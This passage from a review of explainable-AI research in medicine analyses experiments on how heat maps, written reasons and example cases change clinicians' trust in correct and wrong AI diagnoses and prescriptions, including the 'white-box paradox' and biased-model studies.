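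The column on right advice, which shows relative AI reliance, is the most relevant to correct predictions. With the 97% classifier, people corrected 26% of their errors when they saw no highlights and 19% when they saw random ones. With the 76% classifier, the figures were 33% and 19%. The paper reports no significance test for these differences, and people could only correct errors they had made, so the percentages may be based on few cases. But the differences suggest that random highlights made people less willing to accept a correct label, even where the questionnaire found no difference between random and faithful highlights.

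Random words are both unfaithful and nonsensical, so the experiment could not separate the effects of faithfulness and alignment. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied alignment alone. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the others. One group saw no explanation, a second saw red boxes around distinguishing features, such as the ears and snout, and a third saw boxes around the background or an indistinct patch of fur.

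The students then predicted whether the system would classify each of 50 new photographs correctly, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen boxes in irrelevant places underestimated the system on both measures and at both levels of accuracy. They predicted significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, but their percentage estimates differed significantly only from those of students who had seen no boxes. Sensible boxes did not raise students' estimates above those of students who had seen none.

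The students could easily tell whether the system had labelled a cat or dog correctly, yet they still underestimated its accuracy. Their pessimism about new photographs may have been reasonable. Nourani and colleagues pointed out that a box in an odd place may accurately show what the classifier used, and a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could well fail on the next set of pictures. The students' estimates of the accuracy they had just observed are harder to defend. The task may also have exaggerated the effect, because students had to rate how well the boxes explained each label, which made the boxes hard to ignore.

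### Doctors' ratings of accurate models

Han and colleagues varied faithfulness and alignment separately. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which models to recommend. In the medical task, the models distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Participants first diagnosed each X-ray themselves, then saw a heat map with its F-score, the measure of faithfulness described earlier, and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

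There were four X-rays, and the researchers told participants that each came with a different model and that every model was 97% accurate. The heat map covered either the diseased area or an irrelevant one, and the F-score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The analysis left out five doctors who had not diagnosed all four X-rays correctly. The remaining 17 gave these ratings:

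| Comparison | Average difference in doctors' ratings |
|---|---|
| Aligned minus unaligned, when both were faithful | 1.81 |
| Aligned minus unaligned, when both were unfaithful | 1.11 |
| Faithful minus unfaithful, when both were aligned | 0.82 |
| Faithful minus unfaithful, when both were unaligned | 0.11 |

The first difference is nearly half the scale, and it may be warranted. Suppose a heat map with an F-score of 0.95 covers a metal token in the corner. The doctor then has good evidence that the model relies on the token, and the model's accuracy may fall below 97% at another hospital.

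If the same map has an F-score of 0.05, it reveals almost nothing about the model, so it should not change the opinion of a doctor who knows that the model is 97% accurate. Yet the doctors rated models with such maps 1.11 points lower than models whose equally uninformative maps happened to cover the disease. This is the clearest evidence that a wrong explanation can affect clinicians' trust in a model they believe to be accurate.

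The last row of the table supports the same point. A doctor who combined both pieces of information would rate the faithful, unaligned case lowest, because it is the only case in which the map exposes a fault in the model. But the doctors rated it about the same as the unfaithful, unaligned case, and if anything slightly higher.

The experts gave faithfulness some weight, which was sensible. When the heat map covered the disease, a high F-score added 0.82 points. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but the paper misprints this as 0.0001. The results they marked as significant fit 0.0014. The 0.82-point difference, with a p-value of 0.0026, narrowly missed that threshold. Han and colleagues' conclusion that experts go by alignment is therefore right about the larger effect but a little too absolute.

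The appendix appears to contain another error. It lists the same test statistics (5.78 and 4.5) for the doctors' two alignment effects in the X-ray and butterfly tasks, although the average differences were not the same. The p-values given for the X-ray task also fit the 20 doctors in the butterfly analysis better than the 17 in the X-ray analysis. The X-ray figures were probably copied from the butterfly results by mistake, so the exact significance of the X-ray effects is uncertain.

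The butterfly tasks tested the same doctors outside their expertise. In one task, participants judged models that distinguished male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell the sexes apart. Alignment made almost no difference to the doctors' ratings (−0.1 and 0.25), while a high F-score raised their rating of an unaligned explanation by 0.8. In another task, the researchers taught the doctors to tell monarchs from a similar species, and alignment raised their ratings again (by 1.25 and 0.95). So the doctors were able to use the F-score when they had nothing else to go on, but mostly stopped using it once they knew what a good explanation should look like.

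The students' results give weaker support to the paper's other conclusion, that lay people rely on faithfulness. None of the four differences in the students' X-ray results was larger than 0.32, and none was significant.

One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats". Another described checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". Doctors cannot use a heat map with an F-score of 0.05 to check this, even though it looks as if they can.

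The researchers drew all the heat maps by hand and chose extreme F-scores, which real explanations may not have. They also had no group that saw only the accuracy figure, so we can't tell how much of the 1.11 is trust doctors lost because of a bad map and how much is undeserved trust they gained from a good-looking one. Someone advising a regulator might also reasonably mark down a product with a useless explanation, even if its classifier is excellent. The ratings measure stated trust in a model, not whether a doctor would reject a correct diagnosis for a particular patient.

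### Doctors' decisions

Kayser and colleagues tested such decisions with 85 doctors and medical students, who all had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, a program suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

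Participants judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The researchers told them that the four sets came from different models, although the same classifier made all the suggestions. As an incentive to do well, the best fifth of participants received double pay.

Three radiologists had rated the correctness of every explanation beforehand. The researchers split the ratings at the median, which gave four combinations:

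| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | "Revealing" | "Misleading" |
| Right advice | "Confusing" | "Convincing" |

In one confusing case, the program correctly suggested aspiration (food or fluid in the lungs), but the explanations were poor. Participants judged this X-ray less accurately with the explanations than without them.

Compared with no explanation, heat maps lowered doctors' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when the map was correct and the advice wrong, or the reverse. Heat maps with text lowered it by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance, and text alone had no such effect. But these figures pool confusing cases, where a bad explanation can lead a doctor to reject correct advice, with misleading ones, where a good explanation can lead a doctor to accept wrong advice.

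The paper's text compares the types of explanation with each other only for confusing cases. When the advice was right and the explanation poor, participants who saw only written explanations were right 6.6 percentage points more often than those who saw heat maps, and 5.7 points more often than those who saw both. This is weak evidence in favor of written explanations, because participants agreed with the program more often whenever its advice came with writing alone (67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). They would therefore have accepted more right advice even without considering whether the explanation was true. The most important comparison here, between poor explanations of right advice and no explanation, appears only in a chart, without a separate figure in the text.

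The study's design does allow a rough estimate. The advice was right on 56 X-rays and wrong on 24, and a split at the median puts 40 X-rays in each half. If m of these 24 X-rays had misleading heat maps, the other 24 − m had revealing ones, and the remaining 16 + m poor heat maps were confusing. Confusing cases therefore outnumbered misleading ones by 16, whatever the value of m, and made up at least 62.5% of the pool (40 out of 64, when m is 24). If confusing heat maps had done no harm, the misleading ones would have had to lower accuracy by at least 13 points (4.9 / 0.375) to produce the pooled loss.

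That is more than the 10.1 points by which misleading text increased people's acceptance of wrong advice, and text misled people more than heat maps did. Poor heat maps therefore probably caused some participants to reject right advice, though this inference relies on a pooled average that is itself uncertain. Some of the effects were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

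A poor explanation was only weak evidence that the advice was wrong. At most 24 of the 40 X-rays with poor explanations had wrong advice, so a doctor who rejected the advice on all 40 would have rejected correct advice at least 16 times. The proportion could differ in a hospital, because the researchers selected X-rays to get an even spread of good and bad explanations.

When the advice was wrong, participants were least accurate with text alone, scoring 6.2 points lower than with heat maps alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. When the explanation and the advice were both correct or both wrong, the combination was the most useful, beating text alone by 7.1 points and heat maps alone by 4.5. The paper gives the combination's advantage over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another.

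Participants who correctly rejected the program's wrong advice rated heat maps as more useful when the maps were less correct. Doubting advice that comes with a strange map thus helps people reject wrong suggestions, but it can also make them reject correct ones, so its overall value depends on how often each case occurs.

In this study too, participants' stated trust did not match how much the explanations actually helped them. They liked the written explanations best. They thought the model with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four sets had the same accuracy. Like the students who judged cats and dogs, they took the quality of the explanations as a sign of the quality of the predictions.

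All of these results have two weaknesses. First, the three radiologists agreed only moderately about which suggestions were right (their kappa scores were between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the "right" advice was debatable. Second, the researchers could not assign poor explanations at random, because they used what the model produced for each X-ray. The X-rays with poor explanations may also have been harder for people to read. Comparing them with similar X-rays shown without an explanation reduces this problem, and the statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty.

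A study from outside medicine comes closer to testing correct advice paired with a bad reason. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 Master's students of artificial intelligence 19 logic puzzles to solve with a simulated chatbot. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly, with a sound explanation for seven and a wrong one for six. In one puzzle, it correctly advised dropping "flowers" from a list but said the other words were colours, when the actual reason was that they were all names of flowers.

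The students did significantly worse when correct advice came with a wrong reason than when it came with a sound one, even though the puzzles with wrong reasons were easier. A randomly chosen score from the puzzles with sound reasons would be higher than one from the puzzles with wrong reasons about 79% of the time. Scores fell more among students who were weaker at the puzzles.

The researchers call this the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence), which they define as a wrong explanation making people wary of correct advice, so that they eventually discard it. It is named after the halo effect in psychology, where one trait of a person influences how people judge that person's other traits. In its counterpart, the "white-box paradox", a plausible explanation persuades people to accept wrong advice.

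The results do not quite fit the definition. The students were not significantly less confident in their answers after the wrong explanations, so Cabitza and colleagues inferred that they had not noticed anything wrong. If so, the students had no reason to be wary. Some may instead have believed the false reason, applied it to the puzzle and arrived at a different answer. Or they may have had doubts that a study of 22 people was too small to detect, since the difference in confidence had a p-value of 0.086. The study also lacked a group that received no explanations. The experiment shows that a wrong explanation can undo the benefit of correct advice, but not whether distrust was the cause.

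### Violated expectations and rival accounts

Papenmeier and colleagues explained their results by an "expectation mismatch". People assume that a classifier reasons roughly as they do, and when the highlighted words make no sense to them, they feel deceived and lose trust. The 76% classifier already made visible mistakes, and the random highlights were a second disappointment, which would explain why trust fell there in particular. Participants' predictability ratings also fit this account. The 3% classifier always gave the opposite label to the 97% one, so the two were equally predictable. But without highlights, participants rated the 97% classifier 3.2 for predictability and the 3% classifier 2.1. They seem to have judged predictability by how often a classifier agreed with them.

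The account implies that an explanation can disappoint only people who know what to expect, and the doctors' ratings support this. The doctors gave lower ratings to unaligned explanations of X-rays and of butterflies they had learned to recognise, but not of butterflies they knew nothing about.

Unlike these two experiments, *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* measured participants' expectations. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a position, with the help of a program that scored each applicant from 0% to 100%. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 points too low for the other three. After each applicant, participants reported how closely the score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the program.

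The inaccurate scores surprised people more, and this surprise statistically accounted for the whole fall in stated trust. It accounted for less of the change in behaviour. Participants stayed about 12 points further from inaccurate scores than from accurate ones, and surprise accounted for about five of those points. Each person rated surprise and trust within moments of each other, so a general dislike of a score could have influenced both ratings.

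Hunsicker and colleagues found evidence that surprise at a prediction goes with lower trust. Half of the participants saw bar charts that explained the scores, and the charts did not make inaccurate scores any more surprising. But the charts for accurate scores were also accurate, so the study did not test whether a poor explanation of a correct prediction causes surprise.

A rival account is that explanations take effort to read, and a confusing one might tire or annoy a doctor until she gives up on the advice. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map and 43.1 with both types. But they spent no more time on incorrect explanations than on correct ones. Effort may explain why some people prefer no explanation, but it cannot easily explain why poor explanations are more harmful than good ones, though decision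 time is only a rough measure of effort.

Distraction is harder to rule out, since a bad heat map may draw a doctor's eyes away from the disease and make her miss it without losing trust in the program. But distraction cannot explain the ratings Han and colleagues collected, because the doctors in the analysis had already made the correct diagnosis before they saw the map. It also cannot explain the underestimates in the cat and dog experiment, where nobody needed help to find the animal.

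Doctors may reject a correct diagnosis on an X-ray because they look where the program's map points and find nothing there. They would then answer "not present" whether the program was right or wrong. Doctors who distrust the program because its map looks absurd would give the same answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record where doctors look, or ask after each X-ray how much they trust the program. Violated expectations are a well-supported explanation for why doctors give accurate models low ratings, but only one possible explanation for why they reject correct diagnoses.

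Clinicians who have used explanations in their own specialty describe reactions that mostly fit the expectation account. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a tool that predicts a patient's risk and lists the factors that contributed most, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. One chief physician distrusted the tool when it prioritised cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where this contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that it overemphasised uric acid. Another physician objected to a written summary that flagged a digestive disease when the recorded value for that disease was zero. This complaint fits the account less well because it concerns a plain error more than a surprise.

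Participants reported a lower mental workload with the tool than without it (41.6 against 47.5 on a 100-point scale), so these clinicians' distrust was not simply a reaction to extra work. It is unclear from the interviews whether the distrust was misplaced. Zhu and colleagues did not report whether the predictions that came with the odd factors were correct, and a model that overweights uric acid may deserve some suspicion.

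Another doctor, however, welcomed a surprising explanation. She usually watched albumin and potassium, but the tool emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said that this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the literature. The explanation differed from her expectations as much as from the chief physician's, but she could imagine a medical reason for the unfamiliar factors. An unexpected explanation seems to reduce trust mainly when the clinician finds it implausible, and clinicians can misjudge what is plausible.

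Lower trust does not always lead to rejection of the prediction either. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, participants said they treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a clue to how trustworthy the system's decision was. People with less trust in the system also made more use of the underlying evidence, and one said that distrust had made it necessary to check the system's claims. Likewise, a doctor who sees an absurd heat map can go back to the X-ray, and she will accept the diagnosis if the finding is clear enough. That may be one reason unaligned heat maps lowered ratings of accurate models by between a quarter and a half of the scale, while mismatched ones lowered doctors' accuracy by only about five percentage points.

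## When a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong prediction

A plausible explanation can also make wrong advice easier to accept, an effect called the white-box paradox. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, warn that explanation software may only make a black box look transparent without making it so. Like any other output, an explanation can be wrong, and a wrong explanation that is clear and reassuring can mislead its readers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) also uses "white-box paradox" for rejecting right advice, but describes accepting wrong advice as perhaps the worse failure.

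*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with her understanding, even though the model does. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia in a patient who actually has heart failure, and the explanation is hazy shadows low in both lungs. The shadows are there and pneumonia can cause them, so a doctor who checks the explanation finds nothing wrong. But heart failure can cause them too. The explanation has alignment and even explanation correctness, although the diagnosis is wrong.

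Doctors often follow wrong advice even when it has no explanation. So to show that an explanation persuaded them, an experiment has to compare the same wrong advice with and without the explanation.

### Wrong advice without a model's explanation

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case histories. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had produced them and others that an experienced radiologist had.

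| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 28% | 42% |
| Followed one | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about 50% of the time, and the other physicians about 62%. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but this had no detectable effect on how often they followed it.

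All participants in the experiment received advice, so some might have made the same mistakes without it. Several cases tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart. The researchers counted every rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong, so the true error rate may have been higher.

The wrong advice paired a diagnosis with a list of plausible X-ray findings that supported it. No model produced these findings, but participants may have read them much like a written explanation. The experiment shows how readily doctors accept wrong advice, but not how much the supporting findings contributed.

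Another experiment found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, while a supposed AI product suggested a category for each. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and this may have made readers less watchful later.

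### Can doctors tell that an explanation is wrong?

Cabitza and colleagues tested written explanations with 44 cardiology residents and specialists, who diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A simulated AI system gave the right diagnosis 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made eight of the 20 wrong or not fully relevant. Participants saw the system's diagnosis and then the explanation, after which they could revise their answer. They also rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was.

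Wrong explanations received slightly lower ratings than correct ones, but the difference was not significant. With only 20 ECGs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the ratings provide little evidence that the readers could reliably pick out the wrong explanations.

Readers who rated the explanations highly tended to trust such systems more at the end of the experiment (a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also changed their diagnoses more often, with a correlation of 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong. The second correlation is the one the white-box paradox predicts, but it was not significant (p = 0.077).

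These correlations cannot show that the explanations caused the changes. Every participant received both advice and explanations, and Cabitza and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the two. The simulated system was also more accurate than the average reader, which is a good reason to trust it.

### Reasons that the model never used

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, included a group without explanations. Their 162 participants, who were not recruited as clinicians, classified cases from two of three datasets, which covered a person's risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, and whether water was safe to drink. A system called SAL3 offered a prediction for each case. SAL3 was in fact a random classifier, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time.

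The researchers also developed an algorithm that produced plausible explanations for these random predictions. For a prediction of low stroke risk, for example, participants read that 86.36% of people with similar values for age, blood sugar and other listed features were also at low risk. The percentage was true of the data, but the explanation was unfaithful because SAL3 had not used any of those features.

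When participants initially disagreed with SAL3, the odds that they switched to its answer were 2.18 times as high with explanations as without (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). The estimated chance of switching rose from about 71% to 87% among people with no confidence in their first answer, and from about 10% to 14% among confident people. Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust in the system and more confidence in their final answers.

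The analysis counted switches to right and wrong predictions together, so it does not show the effect of wrong advice alone. But a system that is right only half the time on two-way choices gives no useful information, so any added trust in it is unwarranted.

An explanation can also hide a fault that people would otherwise object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with experts in law and criminal justice, not doctors, using a classifier for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. The misleading explanation left out both and listed acceptable factors, such as earlier time in jail. Experts who saw it were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier than experts who saw the actual rules. Because the study's figure doesn't include a comparison with no explanation, it doesn't measure how much trust the misleading explanation added.

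### Heat maps of a biased model

In a 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians resist a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. *The Hospitalist* reported that 226 saw predictions with heat maps and 231 saw predictions alone.

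Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) were present. The first two cases had no prediction and served as a baseline, the next six included a prediction, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

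Some predictions came from a standard model with reasonable accuracy, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

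Clinicians made the correct judgement 73% of the time at baseline. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each kind of model.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When clinicians used the biased models, their diagnostic accuracy fell to about 62% without heat maps and 64% with them. Without heat maps, most of the drop came from clinicians more often diagnosing diseases that patients did not have (lower specificity).

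The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points, which was not a significant improvement. They did not add to the loss, which the wrong predictions caused, so the experiment is not strictly an example of the white-box paradox. Clinicians followed the predictions even though the heat maps showed the bias, as LIME's patches of snow had in the husky study.

Two other studies also suggest that explanations offer little protection against wrong predictions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites an experiment on psychiatric medication in which explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, explanations did not significantly increase how closely people followed the AI's suggestions. Several participants commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible,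 which may partly explain this result.

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 people for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), describing them as physicians although 15% were medical students. For each of several kinds of explanation, respondents judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all kinds, 50% trusted the false diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, even though respondents found them harder to understand than a diagnosis with no explanation.

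The study used only one wrong diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so the heat maps may have been paired with a more misleading case. The paper also does not separately report how often respondents trusted wrong diagnoses that had no explanation, so the 50% figure is not enough to tell whether explanations helped or harmed. Gaube's radiologists followed wrong advice at about the same rate.

### Why clinicians did not heed the heat maps

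Jabbour told The Hospitalist she was surprised that the heat maps hadn't worked, because the team had made them obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. In the husky study, at least seven of the ten students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it after seeing a similar fault.

One difference is how easily people could check the answer. Anyone who knows the two animals can usually tell a husky from a wolf, so they can spot a wrong label without an explanation. By contrast, clinicians without AI help were wrong on 27% of their judgements about respiratory failure. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that people who cannot judge an answer directly rely on other cues, including the mere presence of an explanation, while people who can judge it may use the explanation to find errors. This would explain both results, but the results come from separate studies.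 Sadeghi and colleagues did not test whether difficulty changes the effect, because all three of their tasks were hard to check.

The faults also differed in how easy they were to name. A student who sees a highlighted patch of snow can immediately tell that the model is detecting snow. A heat map shows only location, so a clinician who sees highlighted ribs and vertebrae has to work out that the model is looking at bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model is using age in place of signs of pneumonia. The graduate students had also all taken a course in machine learning. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating", and The Hospitalist lists as a limitation that other kinds of clinicians might have understood the explanations better than those who took part.

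The tasks also differed. The students judged the classifier itself and could compare ten of its predictions. The clinicians diagnosed patients, and their six cases included both standard and biased predictions. A clinician who noticed one strange map might have dismissed it as a quirk. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, too, people who were not warned about spurious signals failed to detect them with any of the explanation methods.

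The two studies also measured different outcomes, stated trust in the husky study and diagnoses in Jabbour's. Some clinicians may have distrusted the biased model but still given its prediction some weight, particularly when unsure. Similarly, Gaube's radiologists rated supposed AI advice as worse than a colleague's but followed it as often. The heat maps may therefore have lowered clinicians' trust without improving their decisions.

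Jabbour's experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most. A version that asked clinicians to evaluate the model before diagnosing anyone would help by showing whether they could recognise the fault when looking for it.

### Written reasons for right and wrong prescriptions

Written reasons usually support a model's recommendation whether it is right or wrong, whereas a biased model's heat map at least contains evidence against its prediction. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested written reasons with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 scenarios, for a total of 3,855 decisions.

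The task was to choose the right drug from five, although the paper calls these decisions diagnostic. In one scenario, a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack needed a drug to improve his blood fats. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gave atorvastatin a 70% probability and fenofibrate 30%. Students in the explanation groups also read a paragraph that compared his blood results with recommended limits and described what each drug does.

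Students distributed 100 percentage points among the five drugs, once before the advice and once after. Their accuracy was the percentage they gave to the right drug. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting their real beliefs. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Effect of explanation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points (4.9 to 7.7) |
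| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points (−8.0 to −1.8) |

This is direct evidence for the white-box paradox, because the researchers assigned explanations at random and the interval for wrong advice excludes zero. Kayser and colleagues similarly found that misleading text made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. After wrong advice alone, students had only 14.3 points left on the right drug, and adding the explanation removed about a third of them.

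Khanna and colleagues explain the effect with a model of how people should update their beliefs. Suppose that a student gives the recommended drug a probability p before the advice, and that the AI is right with probability μ. If the AI's errors fall equally on the other four drugs, her new probability for the recommended drug should be

pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

With p = 0.30 and μ = 0.73, the probability is 0.82. In the researchers' model, an explanation multiplies pμ by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how strongly the student responds to quality. If the multiplier is 2, the probability rises from 0.82 to 0.90. The model assumes that explanations seem equally good on average whether the advice is right or wrong, so a wrong drug gains as much from the multiplier as a right one.

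The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify a student's change of mind. In the paper's example, a move from 0.30 to 0.85 implies an accuracy of about 85%, but the formula gives 77%. When the advice was right, students who saw explanations behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above the true figure. Students without explanations behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, so most of the excess reliance came from the advice, and explanations added 4.3 points.

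Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Explanations increased students' movement towards the recommended drug by 7.7 points when the advice was wrong and by 2.3 points when it was right. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because students had often chosen the right drug already, which left them less room to move when the advice was right. Even a perfectly rational student would, on average, move further towards advice that surprised her.

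Giving the probabilities did not prevent the harm. When wrong advice came with an explanation, students did 3.1 points worse if they saw a single recommendation and 6.6 points worse if they saw probabilities for two drugs. The researchers took this as a sign that explanations turn stated uncertainty into false certainty. But the standard errors are 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the 3.5-point difference could easily be chance. Students who saw both probabilities and an explanation also resisted wrong advice slightly more often than students who saw a single recommendation with no explanation (11.6% against 10.4%).

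### An average gain that can still be unsafe

Since accuracy in this experiment is an average of probabilities, the two effects can be weighted by how often the AI is right or wrong:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

Explanations therefore improved the students' accuracy overall. The AI accuracy at which the gain and the loss would cancel out, p, follows from

p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9

which gives p = 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. Above that level explanations would help on average, and below it they would harm. The figure is rough. Taking the least and most favourable ends of both confidence intervals gives 62% and 19%. It also assumes that explanations would have the same effects with a better or worse AI system, although people might learn to discount one that was often wrong.

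A hospital may not know whether its model is accurate enough for explanations to prevent more errors than they cause, because a model's accuracy can fall when it is used on new patients. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, so explanations could do harm even with a model well above the required accuracy. In 1,000 decisions like those in the experiment, explanations would add about 46 right answers when the AI was right and remove about 13 when it was wrong. If the added errors were more than about 3.5 times as harmful as the errors avoided, patients would be worse off on average. That could happen if explanations mostly helped doctors avoid slightly unsuitable drugs but occasionally persuaded them to prescribe a dangerous one.

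The average also combines opposite effects. Explanations raised students' accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when they had first favoured the wrong drug and the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong and students had first favoured the right drug, so that their own judgement could have protected the patient, explanations lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%.

Khanna and colleagues further divided the students by their initial accuracy and confidence. Explanations helped confident students with low accuracy the most, with an average gain of 9.9 points. Accurate but less confident students, whom the researchers call "humble experts", lost 0.7 points on average, because they lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice. The analysis was exploratory, and it found no significant difference between accurate students and others in how much explanations of wrong advice harmed them. Hospitals should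 therefore not yet use these results to choose who sees explanations.

Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong. The researchers measured certainty by summing the squares of the five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even spread and 1 for complete confidence in one drug. After wrong advice, the average was 0.840 without explanations and 0.886 with them. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong prescription has less reason to look it up or ask a colleague. The experiment could not measure the effects of those missed checks because it ended with the student's answer.

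## Heat maps, similar cases and feature lists compared

The medical students in Wuhan read explanations written as paragraphs. Software can also explain a prediction by marking the part of the image that led to it, showing a similar case, or listing the features that counted for and against it. Image markings are the most common choice for skin cancer. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found them in 17 of 26 papers, while eight used text based on concepts that dermatologists know. But a common format may not be effective, and clinicians may like one that doesn't improve their diagnoses.

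### Marking the place

In 2022, Drew Prinster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and other US institutions ran a randomised experiment with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The participants diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases from the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues. After viewing each X-ray, they saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI tool and could accept, change or reject it. Six of the eight suggested diagnoses were right.

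One group saw a box around the area of the patient's X-ray that had supposedly led to the suggestion. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. The researchers called the box a local explanation and the comparison a global one, because the comparison describes how the tool reaches its diagnoses in general. Radiologists prepared both types of explanation by hand. The table shows how often physicians gave the correct diagnosis.

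| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

When the advice was right, the 7.5-point advantage of boxes was highly significant. About half of it came from two of the eight cases, a hernia and a broken rib. Without those two cases, the figures are 96.6% and 92.9%. A box may help most when the abnormality is easy to overlook, since another patient's broken rib does not show where to look in the current patient.

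When the advice was wrong, the 2.5-point disadvantage of boxes was not significant. The paper gives standard errors of about one point for these two percentages, but the correct values are about three points. The published errors match a calculation that divides by all 1,735 answers in the experiment instead of by the 191 or 238 answers each percentage is based on. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to about 6 points better, so the experiment cannot rule out a serious harm.

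The researchers suspected overreliance because of another measure, "simple trust", which is how quickly physicians bring their diagnosis into line with the advice. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. But physicians also spent less time on advice with a box (about 19 seconds, against 23 with an example), which raises the score even if they follow the advice equally often, so the result is weak evidence of overreliance.

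The format changed what physicians did, but their ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their own confidence did not differ significantly between formats.

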